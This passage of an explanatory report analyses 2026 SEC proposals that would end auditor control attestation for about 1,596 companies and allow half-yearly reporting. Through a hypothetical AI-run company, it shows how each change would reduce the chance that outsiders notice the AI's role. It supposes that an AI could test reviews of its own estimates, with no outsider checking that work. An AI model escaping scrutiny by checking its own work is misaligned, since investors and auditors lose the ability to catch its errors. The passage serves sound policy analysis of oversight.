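| Float at which a company needs attestation | $75 million, or $700 million if revenue is under $100 million | $2 billion |
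| How the company measures its float | Share price on one day, once a year | Average price over ten trading days, in two consecutive years |
| Time as a reporting company | One year, or up to five for emerging growth companies | Five years |

The proposal includes a two-year test because, under the current rules, a brief jump in the share price can change a company's obligations. Suppose the example company's AI makes good acquisitions, and the company's float averages $2.3 billion at the end of June 2028. The company stays exempt that year. If its float is still above $2 billion in June 2029, it needs a control audit for its 2029 annual report, which comes out in early 2030. It then has to keep the audit for at least two years, even if its shares fall.

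The five-year wait applies to companies of any size. A company that went public at a $500 billion valuation could go five years without a control audit, whereas today it would need one by its second annual report. Companies that an AI has run from the start are likely to be young, so the wait may matter more for them than the $2 billion threshold. The SEC asked for comments on whether the largest newly public companies should need the audit sooner.

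### How many companies would lose it

The SEC worked from the 5,976 companies that filed its domestic forms in 2024.

| | Companies | Share of all companies |
|---|---|---|
| Already exempt | About 3,230 | 54% |
| Newly exempt | 1,596 | 26.7% |
| Would keep the audit | About 1,150 | 19% |

The 1,596 companies that would become exempt are 26.7 percent of all companies and 58 percent of the roughly 2,750 that need the audit today, which the SEC rounds to 60 percent. One sentence in the SEC's release mistakenly says the exempt group would grow by 26.7 percent. By the SEC's own figures, it would grow by about half, to about 4,825 companies.

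The companies that kept the audit would account for 93.5 percent of the market's total float. The other 6.5 percent comes to roughly $3 trillion, calculated from the averages the SEC reports.

Market value is a sensible measure of how much investors could lose to bad accounts, but it is less useful for judging whether anyone would notice an AI in charge. An AI can run a company of any size, and fewer analysts and journalists watch a company with a float of $1.5 billion than one worth a hundred times as much.

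### What the example company would keep

An outside firm would still audit the example company's accounts. Management would still assess the company's controls every year, and the two officers would still sign their certifications. The company could choose to pay for a control audit, though the SEC estimates that fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies did so in 2024.

Here is how the chances of noticing the AI would change:

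| Source of evidence | Now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor tests whether people really review the AI's estimates | Required for important controls | Optional |
| The auditor tests who can change the AI's instructions and access rights | Required where they matter to the accounts | Optional |
| The auditor reports a material weakness | To investors, management and the audit committee | To management and the audit committee |
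| The auditor checks journal entries, past estimates and unusual deals for fraud | Required | Required |
| The annual report lists the company's main risks, which might include relying on the AI | Required | Optional |

Today, the auditor has to test the review in which the assistant controller approved a $12 million warranty accrual she didn't understand. Under the proposal, the auditor would still have to understand the controls relevant to its audit of the accounts, and check that they exist and that their design makes sense. It wouldn't have to establish that the assistant controller performs her review properly.

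The auditor could instead ignore her and do its own check of the $12 million against the repair records. The figure might be just as reliable, but the auditor would have much less reason to find out whether anyone at the company had thought about the estimate.

If the auditor came across the problem and considered it serious, it would have to tell management and the audit committee in writing. Management would then have to consider the problem in its own assessment. Investors would find out only if management called the controls ineffective.

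The AI could also take over much of management's assessment. Management may delegate the tests of controls, so the example company could have the AI choose the samples, test the reviews of the AI's own estimates and draft the conclusion. Today, an outside auditor does its own tests and would probably notice if the AI's were worthless. Without attestation, no outsider would have to check the AI's tests.

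The exemption would change little for the $300 million acquisition, because investors were unlikely to learn from the control audit that an AI had chosen which competitor to buy.

Investors may lose more from the new disclosure exemptions. The example company could leave the risk section out of its annual and quarterly reports and shorten the description of its business. A company that openly relied on an AI would probably have mentioned it in one of those two sections. The example company would still have to discuss its results and announce major events on Form 8-K.

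### Certifying twice a year

On May 5, two weeks before the filer proposal, the SEC proposed to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Permit Public Companies To Report Semiannually* explains that a company would choose each year by ticking a box on the cover of its annual report. If it chose half-yearly reports, one new Form 10-S would replace its three quarterly reports. The form would contain much the same information for a longer period. An accountant would review the figures without auditing them, and the officers would have to certify the report.

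Each officer would therefore sign two certificates a year instead of four. The longer gap would delay disclosures under the clause about changes in internal control, which is the part of the certificate most likely to reveal an AI's role. Suppose the example company hands its bad-debt estimates to the AI on July 1. Today, the change would have to appear in the third-quarter report, which is due by November 9. The SEC plans to adjust the rules that refer to quarters, so the clause would presumably cover the whole half-year, and the change would appear in the annual report. Under the filer proposal, that report would be due by March 31, so investors could wait nine months instead of a little over four.

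With fewer certificates, officers would also have to decide less often whether to sign. This might matter less than it seems. Weston Smith of HealthSouth balked at a second-quarter report and went to prosecutors shortly before an annual report was due, and he would have faced both deadlines under half-yearly reporting too.

Atkins (2026) argues in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* that the SEC's rigid rules prevent companies and their investors from choosing the reporting frequency that suits them. Three bodies that represent investment advisers, financial planners and analysts disagree. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that they warned half-yearly reports would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients. Four Wharton School professors (Schrand, Zhu and colleagues, 2026)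 also object, arguing in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

Many companies may keep reporting every quarter anyway. Analysts expect it and loan agreements may require it, according to a Mondaq article. However, a company could satisfy analysts with a quarterly press release and file only half-yearly reports with the SEC. Investors would still see the quarter's profit, but no officer would have certified it.

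### What attestation adds

In the SEC's data, companies with the audit differ greatly from those without it. The SEC groups the companies by its present categories, in which large accelerated filers have a float of at least $700 million and accelerated filers generally have one between $75 million and $700 million.

| Category | Reported a material weakness in a typical recent year | Reported one four years running, to 2024 |
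|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filers, all audited | 5% | 0.4% |
| Accelerated filers, mostly audited | 16% | 4% |
| Non-accelerated filers, exempt | 42% | 25% |

The audit doesn't account for the whole difference, because exempt companies are much smaller, and a company with three accountants can't easily separate their duties. The audit also affects these numbers in opposite ways, since it uncovers weaknesses that managers missed and gives managers a reason to fix weaknesses before the year ends.

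The figures on how long weaknesses last are more suggestive. Among companies that reported a weakness in 2024, more than two-thirds of the exempt ones had reported one for four years in a row, compared with about 30 percent of accelerated filers and 11 percent of large accelerated filers. An auditor's adverse opinion may embarrass managers into fixing the problem, or bigger companies may be better able to afford more accountants.

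At companies that have both management's and auditors' reports, the two find ineffective controls at almost the same rate, but each will have heard what the other found, so comparing the reports doesn't settle how much auditors add. In a 2011 study ordered by Congress, the SEC's staff concluded that auditors' testing had generally brought out deficiencies that managers hadn't disclosed before. The staff recommended keeping the audit requirement for companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million.

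Restatements show a smaller difference. The SEC counted serious restatements, in which a company has to reissue past accounts because of a material error. Exempt non-accelerated filers made them only slightly more often than accelerated filers. Emerging growth companies, which are also exempt, made them most often. Neither comparison isolates the effect of attestation. Emerging growth companies are young and might have made more mistakes even with an auditor testing their controls, and the non-accelerated group includes many companies with little or no revenue, which restate less often.

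The SEC's 2020 exemption provided a better test, because it removed the control audit from companies that already had it. A study that the SEC describes compared newly exempt companies, all with revenue under $100 million, with companies that still needed the audit. Most of the newly exempt companies stopped getting the audit. The study found no significant difference afterwards in the material weaknesses that managers reported or in the quality of the accounts. If auditors had been finding many weaknesses that managers would have missed or hidden, the number reported should have fallen.

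This is the best evidence for the proposal, but it may not apply to the example company, which has twenty times the revenue of the largest company in that exempt group. Controls may also take years to weaken. The SEC expects any effect to be gradual, since an auditor will have tested the newly exempt companies' controls recently. Most of the other research dates from the 2000s, when companies and auditors were still learning to do these audits, so the costs and benefits may now be smaller.

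By a rough estimate, about 150 of the 1,596 companies report weaknesses in a typical year, assuming they do so at the average rate for their present categories. Without an auditor, some of their managers would still report the weakness, but others wouldn't look very hard for it. Rice and Weber found that most companies with weak controls reported them as effective even with an auditor involved, which suggests that investors have less to lose than the estimate implies.

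### What it costs

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, published *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) shortly before the SEC began this project. According to the SEC, the GAO looked at 98 companies that had lost their exemption and found that their audit fees rose that year by a median of about $219,000. The GAO attributed only part of the increase to attestation, because a company that is outgrowing its exemption would probably pay its auditor more anyway.

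Two other estimates are in the same range. The SEC put the total cost at $210,000 per company in 2019. A 2017 study estimated that attestation raised audit fees by 8.8 percent, or about $100,000, but warned that staff time and consultants could add a lot to that. But Representative Ann Wagner, who chairs the House subcommittee on capital markets, said the cost could exceed $1 million a year for small companies, according to Soyoung Ho's *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*.

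At the example company, which makes $200 million before tax, $219,000 is about a tenth of 1 percent of profit, and even $1 million would be half of 1 percent. The cost argument is therefore weaker for the companies the proposal would newly exempt than for those already exempt. The GAO found that larger companies pay more for compliance but that the burden is heavier for smaller ones, and most of the newly exempt companies have a float above $700 million. The SEC accepts that the relative burden could be smaller for them, but says the audit's benefits may be smaller too, because larger companies have fewer weaknesses and more outsiders watching them.

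At the GAO's median, the 1,596 companies would together save about $350 million a year. That comes to $2.3 million for each of the about 150 companies that report a weakness, including those whose managers would have reported it anyway. That would be good value if it prevented a large fraud, but poor value if it only made a company document a review that someone was already doing well.

The SEC expects the whole proposal, including the reduced disclosures, to save companies an average of about $1.9 billion a year over ten years. The attestation savings would be less than a fifth of that if calculated using the GAO's median, though the SEC thinks the median is probably too low for companies of this size.

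Very few exempt companies choose to get the audit, and the SEC infers that most of them consider it not worth the cost. But the company pays for the whole audit, while some of the benefit goes to others, such as investors who become more willing to trust public companies in general. Managers at a company where nobody reads the AI's estimates would have another reason not to volunteer for the audit.

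### The arguments over the proposal

Supporters mostly point to the decline in the number of public companies. The number of companies filing domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, and the SEC hopes that lighter rules will persuade more companies to go public and stay public. At the June 2025 hearing, Wagner called attestation "a major obstacle" for many small companies and asked whether the Act's most burdensome provisions still served investors. The subcommittee that heard Cunningham testify was also considering a draft bill that would have directed the SEC to revise the size thresholds, so the SEC is pursuing by regulation a change that some members of Congress wanted to make by statute.

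Researchers disagree about why companies stay private. Some blame regulation, including the Act. Others point to larger companies buying smaller ones, or to private investors who now supply money that companies once had to raise on the stock market. If the second group is right, the exemption would save the example company some money but wouldn't bring many new companies to the market.

Still, supporters have a point if cheaper rules would persuade a company run by an AI to go public. A private company generally doesn't have to file certifications, an assessment of controls or a Form 8-K, so going public would give outsiders more chances to notice the AI, even without a control audit.

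According to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, the comment letters focused on the $2 billion threshold, the wider exemption from attestation, the five-year wait and the reduced disclosures. Commenters disagreed about how to balance lower costs against the protection investors get from disclosure and auditors.

George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, sent one of the more detailed objections. He supports simplifying the categories but opposes adopting the proposal in its current form (Georgiev, 2026). He argues that Congress designed the emerging growth exemption as a temporary phase-in, and that the SEC would make lighter treatment the permanent default for about 81 percent of companies. Under the proposal, a company could stay below $2 billion for thirty years without ever having a control audit.

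Georgiev also questions whether the SEC has the authority to grant this exemption. In 2010, Congress exempted companies that are neither "large accelerated" nor "accelerated" filers from the audit and left the SEC to define those terms. The SEC now proposes to abolish the accelerated category and raise the threshold for the large accelerated one, which would end an audit required by Congress for most of the companies that now get it. Georgiev invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance.

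The SEC can answer that it used the same power in 2020, when it exempted companies with low revenue. But the history gives Georgiev some support. In the same 2010 law, Congress could have exempted companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million, but instead it told the SEC to study how to reduce the burden on them. It would be a little surprising if Congress had meant to let the SEC exempt companies eight times larger by changing a definition.

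### Where the proposals stand

Neither proposal had become a final rule by late November 2026. The comment period on the filer proposal ended on July 20, and Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026) still described it as pending on November 5. On November 23, A&O Shearman wrote that final rules on the SEC's more significant proposals were expected in early 2027. But BCLP's *SEC 2026 regulatory agenda continues focus on easing disclosure requirements* (2026) notes that the SEC's published agenda gives no date for final action on either proposal.

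Until the SEC adopts the filer rule, the example company still needs its control audit. Even a final rule might not last, because the current administration is entering its last two years and A&O Shearman warns that a new one could reverse its reforms. A company that stopped documenting who reviews its AI's estimates might have to resume a few years later, possibly after the people who used to prepare those estimates had left.
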